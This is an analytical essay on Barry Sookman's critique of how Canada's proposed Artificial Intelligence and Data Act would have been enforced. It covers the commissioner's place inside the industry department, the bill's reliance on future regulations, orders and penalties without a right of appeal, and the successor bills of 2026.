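# Barry Sookman's critique of how Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have been enforced

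## The bill, its enforcement powers and Sookman's part in the debate

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The federal government tabled it in June 2022 as the last of three acts in Bill C-27, which Parliament never passed. AIDA would have allowed one minister to demand a company's records, order an audit and stop the use of an AI system, and a breach could have cost the company a share of its worldwide revenue. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer in Toronto, criticised these enforcement powers in several texts over about a year and a half. He objected that the official who would help enforce the act would sit inside the industry department, that companies would have no right to appeal orders and penalties, and that the fines and offences went too far.

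### What Bill C-27 contained

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022) describe its contents in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, written for the Library of Parliament. The first of its three acts, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the privacy rules that Canadian businesses had followed since 2000. The second would have created a tribunal to impose penalties recommended by the federal Privacy Commissioner. The third, AIDA, had no connection to that tribunal.

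The two privacy acts had already come before Parliament as Bill C-11, introduced in November 2020, which died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021 for an election. AIDA was new, and Sookman complained in January 2023 that the government had consulted the public very little before releasing it. Others also thought it needed more time. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor appearing for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, urged the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which studied C-27, to split AIDA from the privacy bill and revisit it entirely (*Evidence*, 2023).

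AIDA was meant to set common requirements across Canada for AI systems in international and interprovincial trade, and to prohibit certain conduct that could seriously harm people. It emphasized trade because the constitution lets the federal government regulate trade across borders but leaves much else that AI affects, including most health care and employment, to the provinces.

The act would have applied to anyone who, in the course of that trade, designed, developed or made available an AI system or managed its operation. It exempted federal government institutions, and products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. Sookman listed the government exemption among the bill's questionable features because it left the public unprotected from the government's own AI systems.

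### The rules that Parliament would have left for later

AIDA's heaviest duties applied only to a "high-impact system". The Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) defines this as an AI system that meets criteria set out in regulations, but no such regulations existed. A company reading the bill in 2022 therefore could not tell whether a hiring tool or a credit-scoring model would count as high-impact.

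The duties had the same gap, since nearly every one included the phrase "in accordance with the regulations" or similar wording. The Governor in Council, which in practice means the federal cabinet, would have made some of those regulations, and the minister alone would have made others.

| Provision | What regulations would settle | Who would make them |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a high-impact system (s. 5) | The criteria | Cabinet |
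| Safeguards for anonymized data (s. 6) | Which measures to set up | Cabinet |
| Assessing whether a system is high-impact (s. 7) | How to assess it | Cabinet |
| Reducing risks of harm and bias, and monitoring the result (ss. 8–9) | Which measures to set up | Cabinet |
| Keeping records (s. 10) | Which records to keep | The minister |
| Publishing a plain-language description of the system (s. 11) | Timing, manner and any extra content | The minister |
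| Reporting material harm (s. 12) | What counts as material; the notice itself | Cabinet for the first, the minister for the second |
| Administrative monetary penalties (s. 29) | Which breaches, what amounts, what procedure | Cabinet |

Sookman compared the bill to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces could change shape and whose box had no picture on it. He told the INDU committee that AIDA was an affront to parliamentary sovereignty because members were voting on a law whose content someone else would write later.

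The criticism is mostly fair, but the bill did settle some matters itself. It defined harm as physical or psychological injury, damage to property or economic loss, and it tied "biased output" to the grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act. Sookman thought the definition of harm far too loose because it set no minimum, so a trivial loss would count. The separate offences in Part 2 of the act, on illegally obtained personal information and on dangerous or fraudulent systems, did not depend on regulations or on whether a system was high-impact. Sookman's statement to the committee that the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), would "make and enforce the regulations" also simplifies the legal position. Cabinet would have made the most important regulations. The department would presumably have drafted them, so the practical difference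 may be small, but the minister could not have defined a high-impact system alone.

There is also a reasonable case for delegation, because AI changes quickly and cabinet can amend a regulation much faster than Parliament can amend a statute. This is the thinking behind the reference in C-27's preamble to an "agile regulatory framework". Thomasen, at the same hearing as Sookman, also criticised the missing definition of a high-impact system but drew nearly the opposite lesson. She thought a single high bar would leave out too many harmful systems, and her organisation would have dropped the threshold altogether and let regulations develop differently for different kinds of system.

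Sookman's position was narrower than his language about sovereignty suggests, since he did not ask Parliament to write every technical rule into the act. In his post of 20 December 2023, he complained that the bill lacked even general principles to guide whoever wrote the regulations, and he pointed to a draft British AI bill that had some. This seems the better version of the argument, because apart from its two broad purposes and its definitions of harm and bias, AIDA contained little that cabinet could have used to decide how strict to be, or that a court could have used to review the regulations.

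### Three means of enforcement

The bill would have let the minister in charge, by default the Minister of Industry, issue orders ranging from a demand for records to an instruction to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could have named a senior departmental official as AI and Data Commissioner to help with the work. Cabinet had yet to write the scheme for administrative monetary penalties, which let a regulator penalize rule-breaking without a criminal prosecution. Prosecutors could also have taken companies or individuals to court for offences, with fines tied to global revenue and, for the offences in Part 2, possible prison terms for individuals.

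The missing regulations affected these powers unevenly. The penalty scheme could not exist without them. The bill's text provided for prosecution for breach of the main duties and set maximum fines, but the conduct that would count as a breach was still mostly unknown. Sookman told the INDU committee that its members could see fines of up to $10 million or 3% of revenue, yet had "no idea what the regulations will require". Without knowing what a typical breach would be, it is hard to say whether a fine was disproportionate or how badly a company would need an appeal. This uncertainty affects all of Sookman's objections to enforcement, strengthening some but weakening others, because regulations could have supplied part of what he found missing.

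### Sookman and his four texts

Sookman was senior counsel at McCarthy Tétrault, a large Canadian business law firm, where he practised technology, intellectual property and privacy law. He had written an eight-volume treatise on computer and internet law. He told the committee he was appearing in a personal capacity. He sat on the advisory council of the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank that later published his longest case against the bill.

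Sookman published his first long analysis of AIDA on his blog on 30 January 2023. He compared the bill with plans in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States, and asked whether one department should regulate AI across every sector. He was already questioning whether it was too early for any such law, but the post ended with practical recommendations for fixing the bill, which he wanted officials, the minister and Parliament to consider "when debating and amending AIDA".

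Sookman's criticism had hardened by the time he testified on 28 November 2023, when he called AIDA "fundamentally flawed". He told the committee that a law on a new technology should protect the public without hindering innovation, be understandable, respect Parliament and the division of powers with the provinces, and have an efficient and accountable regulator. On each of these tests, he said, AIDA either failed or had effects that nobody could know. As an alternative, he described a hub-and-spoke model, in which existing agencies regulate AI in their own sectors while a central body sets standards, coordinates and deals with gaps. He also warned that a middle-sized country took a risk by legislating ahead of its main trading partners.

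Sookman's post of 20 December 2023 dealt with amendments that Champagne had sent to the committee, including a first list of high-impact uses. He called the new factors for adding systems to the list "a significant improvement", but noted that cabinet only had to consider them and could still regulate a system that met none of them. The key duties still depended on future regulations. He wrote that the government should narrow the list before passing the act if it knew what it wanted to regulate, and that there was no reason to hurry if it did not.

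The Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2024) published the last of the four texts, *Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws*, in June 2024. Much of it repeats the December post, in places almost word for word, but Sookman changed his advice. He now advised Canada to "wait and see", follow the United States, the United Kingdom and other partners, and avoid locking itself into one form of regulation while other G7 countries were still deciding. The institute noted that Sookman had worked independently and that the opinions were his own.

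Sookman gradually moved from trying to amend the bill towards trying to stop it, though he had doubts about timing from the start. The shift is partly explained by the minister's amendments, which did not address most of Sookman's complaints, and by the committee's clause-by-clause review of C-27, which began on 8 April 2024 and left little time for redesign. His proposals therefore need to be read with their dates in mind, because the remedies he suggested in January 2023 assumed that AIDA would pass in some form, while his arguments of June 2024 did not.

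### The end of the bill and what followed

C-27 was still in committee when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, at the request of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Prorogation ends a session, and bills still before Parliament lapse, as Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* explains. Wagner, of the law firm Gowling WLG, also dates the end of C-27 to 6 January. A general election followed in April.

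No government has reintroduced AIDA. The federal AI strategy of 4 June 2026, "AI for All", contains no comprehensive AI law, and Durell, Emery and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Canada's 'AI for All' strategy chooses flexibility over rules* that none is coming in the near term. Some commentators welcome the pause. In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota want Ottawa to coordinate its existing rules before writing new ones, an approach close to Sookman's hub-and-spoke model.

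Instead, the government has introduced narrower bills. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, dates from 10 June 2026 and would give AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, as Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. It also covers social media platforms, and a new Digital Safety Commission would oversee it. The bill was before the Commons heritage committee at the start of December 2026.

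C-34 has revived the argument about delegation. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told that committee on 1 December that the bill left 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to a commission that did not yet exist (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). One government defence was that settling everything in the text would take a 1,500-page bill. Geist found this implausible (2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*).

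The privacy half of C-27 also has a successor, Bill C-36, which Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, introduced on 15 June 2026. Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) lists it at second reading in the House of Commons. The bill includes provisions on automated decisions, but it has no equivalent of AIDA and no tribunal, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. A Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over responsibility for private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner. Gowling WLG lists penalty ceilings of $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and $25 million or 5% for certain offences, which are the same as those in the CPPA.

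OpenMedia's campaign page, *Fix Bill C-36*, objects that cabinet would appoint the new commission and that the commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. Sookman earlier made a similar complaint about ISED, though the new commission would at least be a separate body, unlike AIDA's commissioner.

Sookman returned to the INDU committee in 2026 for a study of AI, and posted about the appearance on 2 June in *AI Regulation in Canada* (Sookman, 2026). That was two days before the strategy came out and eight days before the first of the new bills, so he was not commenting on C-34 or C-36. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36* (2026), published the day after Solomon introduced the privacy bill, told organisations to expect new consent requirements and a regulator with "strong enforcement powers". The firm was summarising the bill and did not apply Sookman's earlier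 objections to the new commission.

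## The AI and Data Commissioner inside the industry department

The AI and Data Commissioner would have had little in common with Canada's Privacy Commissioner, despite the similar title. Section 33 of the 2022 bill let the minister designate "a senior official of the department" as Commissioner, to assist in administering and enforcing Part 1 of the act. It also let the minister delegate to that official any power or duty under Part 1, except the power to make regulations. Because both provisions used the word "may", the minister could have named no Commissioner, or named one and delegated nothing. The bill set no term of office, qualifications or grounds for removal, and it did not require the Commissioner to report to Parliament.

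The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, is an officer of Parliament. Cabinet appoints the Commissioner after consulting the party leaders and getting the approval of both houses, and can remove the Commissioner only at the request of both houses. The term is seven years, and Philippe Dufresne began his in June 2022, as Charland and colleagues note. A minister who dislikes an investigation therefore cannot replace the Commissioner, although Parliament can still shrink the office, as Bill C-36 would.

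Sookman's January 2023 post overstated the Commissioner's role by saying it included "the right to establish regulations to be made by the Governor in Council". Section 33 barred the minister from delegating the power to make ministerial regulations, and the power to make Governor in Council regulations belonged to cabinet, not the minister.

Cabinet could have moved the Commissioner's job from ISED to another department, such as justice, without amending the act. Under section 31, it could have designated any minister to run Part 1, and the Commissioner would have come from that minister's department. In any department, however, the Commissioner would still have worked for a minister.

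### One ministry for policy, rules and enforcement

Sookman's main objection was that a single ministry would be responsible for law, policy, administration and enforcement. He drew on Mardi Witzel, who had called this arrangement "the most curious aspect of the proposed law" when writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. According to Witzel, good practice keeps regulatory decisions at arm's length from politics when public confidence depends on the regulator appearing impartial, or when its decisions could seriously affect particular interests. AI regulation plausibly meets both conditions. Witzel still expected Parliament to revise the bill, and concluded only that the institutional arrangements deserved an open discussion of their own.

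Departmental regulators are ordinary in Canada, however. Sookman acknowledged that the federal government regulates food and drugs, hazardous products and consumer safety in a similar way. He argued that AIDA should be treated differently because the other statutes define what they regulate much better, and because AI will be far more widespread than any of those products. The first reason means that his objection depends partly on what the bill left out. If Parliament had written a detailed act, a department enforcing it would have looked much like Health Canada enforcing the rules on drugs. Witzel's argument does not depend on the bill's lack of detail, because a regulator can appear partial even when its rules are clear.

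Sookman also objected that the Commissioner would not answer to Parliament. The minister would have answered to Parliament for the Commissioner's actions, as ministers do for the rest of their departments, but the bill did not make the Commissioner directly accountable through, for example, a report to Parliament or a parliamentary vote on the appointment. This matters more for individual cases than for general policy, because members of Parliament can question a minister about the direction of AI regulation but will rarely know that an official has dropped an investigation. A company involved in an individual case would have had no right of appeal.

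Sookman's complaint was about concentrated power and an unaccountable bureaucracy, rather than regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Others argued explicitly that there was a risk of capture, because ISED would both promote and regulate AI. The INDU committee heard this argument at its 102nd meeting. Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company behind the BlackBerry, also made it, as did Sam Andrey of the Dais, a policy institute in Toronto. *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, an earlier report on the bill that Andrey co-wrote with Tessono, Stevens and others, found that Canada's effort to regulate AI had not matched its investment in developing it.

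*Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025) argues more broadly that ISED drafted AIDA explicitly with economic development in mind, and that the benefits of AI go disproportionately to the AI industry. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, also objected to the lack of an independent Commissioner, according to OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*. In testimony on openparliament.ca, another witness said that AIDA "denies independent oversight", but their warning about regulatory capture concerned the bill's privacy tribunal.

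A captured ISED would go easy on companies, delay investigations and write weak rules. Sookman's concern was the opposite, that a department with too few limits could regulate almost anything and stop a company's system on its own authority. Both problems could occur at different times or for different companies, since a department might protect large domestic firms and be heavy-handed with others. But someone who fears capture will want a commissioner with more power as well as more independence, while Sookman mostly wanted less power in one place.

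### Expertise and the existing regulators

In January 2023, Sookman doubted that one department could keep up with AI's rapid development in every sector, but he left the question of ISED's competence open. In the Macdonald-Laurier Institute paper of June 2024, he wrote that there was "no basis to believe" that ISED had the knowledge, experience or staff for the job. The department would have had to hire on a massive scale, and the new staff would have had to learn about medicine, banking, transport and many other fields.

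Sookman conceded that the other agencies also lacked AI expertise and would need to develop it, but he thought it better to teach AI to people who already understand medical devices than to teach AI regulators about medical devices. This is a reasonable argument for products with a long regulatory history, but it is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, which belongs to no sector. His approach would also leave a dozen agencies competing for the same small group of specialists, a drawback he did not discuss at length.

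Sookman's examples vary in strength. In the first, he argued that if Champagne, in his "sole opinion", found Health Canada's regulation of medical devices inadequate, AIDA would give the health minister no power to make further rules, and regulation would shift to ISED. But the November 2023 amendments, which the paper was criticising, excluded human medical devices from the initial list of high-impact uses. Cabinet, not Champagne alone, would have had to add them. It would first have had to consider whether another law already regulated them adequately, though the answer would not have bound its decision. AIDA also left the Food and Drugs Act intact, so the government could still have tightened the rules on devices under that act. Devices would more likely have come under two sets of rules than have moved from Health Canada to ISED.

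The second example, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), is better. OSFI supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, and the initial list covered any AI system that helps decide whether to provide someone a service, or at what price. A bank's lending model or an insurer's pricing model would therefore have fallen under AIDA from the start, without any further decision by cabinet. Sookman thought ISED could take over the regulation of financial institutions this way, and that OSFI knew far more about them. But OSFI focuses mainly on whether an institution is financially sound, while AIDA addressed harm and discrimination against individuals, and a profitable lending model can still discriminate. That left a gap for some regulator to fill, though the case for giving that job to ISED instead of a financial regulator was never very clear.

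Sookman's objection was probably strongest on discrimination. He noted that much of the initial list was there because of concerns about bias, which human rights commissions already had experience with. He wanted to keep the fight against discrimination in one place, "whether visited upon the public by algorithms or human beings". A rejected job applicant does not much care which was responsible, but under AIDA might have had to work out whether to approach a human rights commission, ISED or both.

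The Canadian Human Rights Act covers only the federal government and federally regulated employers and businesses, such as banks and airlines. A retailer in Ontario that screens applicants with AI falls under Ontario's Human Rights Code. Sookman acknowledged this limit, and also that the human rights act has no administrative monetary penalties and lacks some of AIDA's tools for gathering information. He suggested extending the Canadian Human Rights Commission's jurisdiction, giving it new powers and working with the provinces. That would have been a much larger reform than moving a few sections of AIDA, and it might have led to the same constitutional disputes he expected from AIDA.

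### The government's case for a departmental regulator

ISED published a Companion Document in early 2023 to explain how it intended to use the act. The text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. The department argued that because AI regulation was new and early enforcement decisions would have important effects on policy, policy and enforcement officials would need to work closely together under the minister's direction, at least in the first years. It said that writing the Commissioner's role into law would separate the role from ISED's other activities and allow a centre of expertise to develop. The Commissioner would also track new risks and help other regulators.

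This argument has some merit, because a regulator that sees how companies fail to comply will learn which rules are badly written, and a department can correct them faster if the same people are involved. But it only supports a temporary arrangement, and the bill set no date or review after which the Commissioner would become independent. Section 33 also did little to provide the promised separation, since it let the minister pick any senior official and did not forbid that person from holding another job in the department.

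Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, called the companion document an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms of the bill. This criticism seems fair as it applies to the Commissioner, since the document described how the government planned to act and a later minister could have acted differently.

### What the November 2023 amendments changed

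The government eventually accepted part of the criticism. In the explanatory notes to Champagne's letter of 28 November 2023, ISED (2023) reported that many stakeholders thought the minister had too many powers and the Commissioner had no clear role. Some also saw a conflict of interest between enforcement and the department's economic priorities. ISED proposed putting the plans from the Companion Document into the act. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows the old and new wording in one text, which makes the changes fairly easy to follow.

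| Subject | Bill of June 2022 | Amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents (s. 13) | The minister could demand records of a company's safeguards and assessments | The Commissioner could demand its accountability framework, a written account of who is responsible for a system and how the company manages risk |
| Classifying a system (s. 14) | The minister could demand more records if a high-impact system might cause harm or bias | The Commissioner could demand the company's own classification, and had to reply in writing with reasons |
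| Audits (s. 15) | The minister could order a company to audit itself or hire an auditor | The Commissioner could order either, or carry out the audit, enter business premises and test the system |
| The minister's part in audits (s. 15.1) | The minister decided | The minister could request an audit by the Commissioner, who had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds |
| Orders to fix, stop or publish (ss. 16–18) | The minister | The minister |
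| Sharing information (ss. 26, 26.1) | The minister could pass information to certain regulators | The Commissioner could pass it to more of them, and eight could send information back |
| Helping other regulators (s. 33.1) | No provision | The Commissioner could make arrangements with nine regulators and ministers |
| Annual report (s. 35.1) | No provision | The Commissioner had to publish one before 1 July |

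The amendments also deleted two lines from section 33, apparently the words that made it the Commissioner's role to assist the minister. They added a duty to consider the size and nature of the businesses the act covered.

Sookman wrote in June 2024 that the amendments "do nothing" to make the Commissioner independent from ISED. Later in the same paper he made the more defensible claim that they did nothing to "realistically" achieve this. The Commissioner would have received investigative powers directly from Parliament, so the minister would no longer have decided whether to delegate them. Section 15.1 was a real protection, because a minister who wanted to pressure a company could not have forced an audit without reasonable grounds, and the Commissioner would have had to give written reasons for refusing. But if reasonable grounds existed and the minister asked for an audit, the Commissioner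 would have had to conduct it, even if other cases seemed more urgent.

Other parts of the text support Sookman. The minister would still have chosen the Commissioner from the department's senior officials, with no fixed term and no protection against removal. The Commissioner could have delegated audits only to the department's employees. The annual report would have gone on a website, with no requirement to present it to Parliament. Under a new subsection, 33(4), the minister would have exercised the Commissioner's powers if the Commissioner was absent or incapacitated, "or if no Commissioner is designated". A minister who found the Commissioner inconvenient could therefore have left the post empty and taken over the investigations. Section 15.1 would then have had no effect, because the minister would have been both making and receiving the requests.

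The amendments left the most important powers with the minister. Only the minister could order a company to correct a breach or shut down a system, unless the minister delegated this, and the amendments widened the shutdown power to cover general-purpose systems. If the Commissioner had found a serious breach and recommended action, the minister could have declined to act. For anyone worried about ISED's ties to the industry, this was the decision that most needed to be independent. ISED conceded in its own notes that the Commissioner "would still sit within ISED", but said it intended key functions to be carried out independently. So "nothing" was an exaggeration, because the amendments made the Commissioner's job clearer, but they gave the Commissioner little security in it.

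### Which remedies would have made the Commissioner independent

Sookman's first proposal, in January 2023, was to split the authority. ISED would keep health and safety, while the justice minister and the Canadian Human Rights Commission would handle bias and discrimination. The Commission operates at arm's length from government, so part of the enforcement would have been independent. The AI and Data Commissioner would have stayed in ISED with a smaller job. The split would have been awkward because many systems raise both problems. For example, an error in software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first can both endanger people and discriminate against them, so the hospital's supplier would have had to satisfy two regulators.

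Sookman also suggested that several ministers take part in making the rules. This would have weakened ISED's control over policy, and the health or transport minister might have caught mistakes that ISED would miss. But it would not have changed how those rules were enforced or the Commissioner's position.

The hub-and-spoke model goes further by leaving enforcement to existing regulators. Sookman based it largely on the British government's approach, and by 2024 he called it the best model. The amended Commissioner had some features of a hub, and ISED used the phrase "central hub". But the amendments let the Commissioner share information and offer help, whereas Sookman wanted the sector agencies to receive tools and authority.

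Under Sookman's model, a regulator's independence would depend on the sector. OSFI is a separate agency whose head serves a fixed term, but Health Canada, like ISED, is a department under a minister. A maker of medical devices would still have answered to a department, though one with more expertise and probably less interest in promoting AI companies. The model therefore answers Sookman's complaint about competence well, but his complaint about independence only in some sectors.

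He also pointed to a private member's bill in the United Kingdom that provided for parliamentary approval of regulations. Lord Holmes of Richmond had introduced it in the House of Lords a few days before Sookman testified. A similar provision in Canada would have given members of Parliament a vote on, for example, the criteria for high-impact systems. This is the most direct answer to Sookman's concern about parliamentary sovereignty, but it would not have affected whom the Commissioner investigated or how.

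Other critics proposed that Parliament appoint the Commissioner, the only one of these remedies that directly addresses the Commissioner's independence. The Commissioner would also need a fixed term, protection from removal and a separate budget. The power to issue orders would have to move from the minister to the Commissioner, or the minister could ignore an independent Commissioner's findings. The government would lose some of the close cooperation between policy and enforcement that it sought in the Companion Document, though regulators can advise departments without working inside them.

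In January 2023, Sookman recommended an independent tribunal to assess administrative penalties, which would have checked one of the regulator's decisions after the investigation was over. He did not recommend that Parliament appoint the Commissioner. In 2024, he criticized the Commissioner's lack of independence as a separate problem, but by then he preferred to take most of the work away from ISED.

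## Orders and administrative penalties without a right of appeal

Under the original bill, the minister could have issued a series of orders to a company before anyone imposed a penalty on it. Suppose a company called Larkspur sells software that listens for falls in elderly people's homes and decides whether to call a nurse. It has customers in several provinces, and cabinet regulations class this kind of software as high-impact.

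### From a demand for records to a stop order

The minister could first have ordered Larkspur, under section 13, to provide its general records, which describe its safeguards and its reasons for classifying the system as it did. The bill required no grounds for suspicion at this point. To order more detailed records under section 14, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system could result in harm or biased output. A few complaints about missed falls would probably have been enough. Larkspur could have written to the department, but the bill gave it no formal way to object, and section 19 required it to comply.

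If the minister then had reasonable grounds to believe that Larkspur had broken one of its main duties or ignored an order for records, the minister could have ordered an audit under section 15. Larkspur would have had to pay for the audit "in all cases", whether it did the audit itself or hired an auditor, and even if the audit found nothing wrong. If it did the audit itself, it could at least have used the report to give its side of the story.

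Section 16 would have let the minister order an audited company to take any measure to address "anything referred to in the audit report", even if the report had found no breach. If the auditor remarked that Larkspur's software missed some falls in large rooms, the minister could have ordered the company to fix this. The section did not require the minister to consult the company or consider the cost.

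The section 17 order to stop using a system had the highest threshold. The minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system's use gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm", but did not need an audit first. The section set no end date for the order and no procedure for lifting it, so Larkspur could have fixed its software and still had to wait for the minister to change the order.

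BLG (2022) noted that the minister could have filed any of these orders in the Federal Court, which would have made them enforceable as orders of that court. No judge would have had to approve them first. The bill did not list disobeying an order as an offence, although it did list obstruction, which might have covered a refusal. Filing was therefore important, because a company that defies a court order risks being held in contempt.

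### Penalties of unknown size

Larkspur might also have faced an administrative monetary penalty under section 29, but the bill did not specify who would decide, on what evidence, or how the company could respond. Cabinet would have settled all of this, and the amounts, by regulation. It could have classed violations as minor, serious or very serious, treated each day of a continuing breach as a new violation, and decided which defences and which reviews or appeals to allow.

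Under the bill, the purpose of a penalty was to promote compliance "and not to punish", and the authorities could not both penalize and prosecute a company for the same act. The bill set no maximum penalty, so in theory cabinet could have set penalties higher than the fines for offences, though a very large penalty would have been hard to reconcile with the stated purpose.

AIDA did not specify the amounts of its administrative monetary penalties, as Blakes noted, but some summaries give figures. Gowling WLG's *Guide to AIDA* wrongly lists fines of up to 3% or 5% of global revenue as administrative penalties. Those percentages apply to offences that prosecutors would have had to prove in court, and the often-quoted $10 million or 3% is the maximum fine for breaching the main duties. Another Gowling WLG overview separates the administrative penalties from the offences.

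The mix-up may come from the CPPA, where the same $10 million or 3% was the maximum administrative penalty, as Charland and colleagues explain.

### The objection to one department doing everything

Sookman objected on due process grounds that the same department would write the rules, find the breach and set the penalty, and that the company would have no express right of appeal. In January 2023, he wrote that the minister would have "unfettered discretion" to impose penalties and prohibit systems. This overstated the minister's discretion, because a stop order would have required reasonable grounds, and cabinet, not the minister, would have decided the range of penalties.

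Section 29 of the bill allowed cabinet to make regulations on "reviews or appeals" of penalties, so Larkspur might eventually have had a way to challenge one. But the bill did not guarantee this, and cabinet could have offered only a review by another official in the same department. The bill had no comparable provision for orders, which could also have done more damage to a company than a modest penalty. Sookman's objection is therefore strongest for orders. He made the same complaint about prosecuted offences, but it is weakest there. A court would have imposed those fines after a trial, and the ordinary rules on criminal appeals would have applied.

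Sookman went further in his testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, saying that the AI and Data Commissioner had "the power to shut down businesses and to levy substantial fines". According to Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), Champagne presented the text of the AIDA amendments to the committee the same day, but Sookman told members he had not seen them, so it is fair to judge his claim by the original bill.

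On that text, the claim is wrong in several ways. Section 17 gave the power to the minister, and the Commissioner would have had it only if the minister delegated it. The power was to stop a high-impact system, not to close a business. That distinction would have made little practical difference to Larkspur, which sells only one product, but a bank ordered to switch off one lending model would have stayed open. Only courts could have imposed fines. Section 29 did not itself give the Commissioner the power to impose administrative penalties, but Cabinet could have done so, as BLG also pointed out.

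### Judicial review and what an appeal would have added

Sookman told the committee that the Commissioner would not be subject to "any express judicial oversight". AIDA did not mention judicial review, but Larkspur could still have sought it under the Federal Courts Act. Anyone directly affected by the decision of a federal minister or official can apply to the Federal Court, normally within 30 days. The court can set the decision aside and send it back. It can also suspend an order while the case continues if the company shows that it has a serious case, that it would suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of convenience favours it.

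The courts also require officials to act fairly when a statute is silent about procedure. The minister would normally have had to tell Larkspur what the problem was and give it a chance to respond, although in an emergency the minister might have done this after making the order. A court could also have checked whether the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that harm was imminent.

A right of appeal would have changed how closely the court looked at the decision. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), a court conducting judicial review normally asks whether the decision was reasonable, meaning that the reasoning holds together and the facts and law justify the result. It does not simply substitute its own answer. If Parliament has provided an appeal to a court, however, the court should treat the decision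 much as it would treat one from a lower court. It decides questions of law for itself, but leaves findings of fact alone unless there is a "palpable and overriding error", an obvious mistake that affected the result. The same standard usually applies to mixed questions, which concern how a legal test applies to particular facts.

If the minister had read "imminent" harm to include any harm likely within a year, Larkspur would have had to show in judicial review that this reading was unreasonable. With a right of appeal, it could have asked the court to decide what the word meant, which would have been valuable under a new act with many untested terms. But whether a dozen missed falls amounted to a serious risk would have been a mixed question of law and fact. On appeal, Larkspur would have had to show an obvious error, which may be no easier to prove than an unreasonable decision.

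Sookman recommended allowing appeals from the minister's orders on questions of law and on mixed questions of fact and law. Appeals on questions of law would have added a good deal, but adding mixed questions would probably have added much less. An appeal would not automatically have suspended the order, and a small company might have lost most of its customers before the court ruled. Sookman noted that the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act gives companies a right to a review of recall orders. A quick review of this kind, by someone other than the official who made the order, might have helped Larkspur more than an appeal, but he did not recommend one for AIDA.

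### Notice when information moves between regulators

Sookman also wanted the department to notify a company when it passed the company's information to another regulator. Section 26 would have let the minister share information with bodies such as the Privacy Commissioner and the Commissioner of Competition if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken, or was likely to break, a law that the recipient enforced. The minister could have shared confidential business information only if doing so was necessary for enforcement and the recipient agreed in writing to keep it confidential. Without notice, a company might have handed over records for a safety inquiry and found out only much later that they had led to a privacy investigation.

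Notice would have let the company object that the information was irrelevant or that the minister had not met the conditions. It could also have warned a company that was about to destroy evidence, so the rule would have needed an exception for such cases. Sookman incorrectly wrote that section 26 did not let the minister share information with provincial human rights commissions. The section included provincial bodies with powers similar to those of the Canadian Human Rights Commission.

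### Would an independent tribunal have been fairer?

Sookman proposed an independent tribunal for administrative penalties. This would have separated the decision on a penalty from the investigation, whereas an appeal only allows the decision to be corrected afterwards. Section 29 let cabinet choose who would run the penalty scheme, so cabinet might have been able to appoint outsiders, but nothing required it to.

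Sookman also criticized enforcement under the privacy half of C-27, even though it had an independent commissioner and a tribunal. He told the committee that companies had only "anorexic" procedural protection before the Privacy Commissioner, who would decide whether there had been a breach and could recommend a penalty. He said the tribunal could reverse the Commissioner only for an error of law, which made most decisions "virtually unappealable", and he complained that it did not have to include a judge.

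Sookman overstated the limits on the tribunal. The CPPA also let it correct findings of fact and of mixed fact and law, but only for palpable and overriding error. His broader point still holds, because even an investigator independent of the government can fail to give a company a proper hearing. Moving the AI and Data Commissioner out of the industry department would not, by itself, have given Larkspur a chance to answer the evidence before a decision.

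Elizabeth Denham, a former British information commissioner, told the same hearing that a similar system worked in the United Kingdom, where companies can appeal the commissioner's decisions to a specialist tribunal. She accepted that appeals were necessary to avoid concentrating too much power in one body. But she wanted the tribunal to have politically neutral members and apply a reasonableness standard. She did not want it to repeat the investigation from the beginning, since this would undermine the commissioner's expertise. British law allows the tribunal to review the commissioner's findings of fact, so its review can be more searching than her description suggests. If Canada did not create a tribunal, she preferred appeals to go straight to the Federal Court of Appeal.

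Denham also regarded fines as a last resort. She thought orders to stop processing data or to delete it were more effective, because large companies can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. If she is right, Sookman's tribunal would have dealt with the less important of the two powers, since he proposed it only for penalties.

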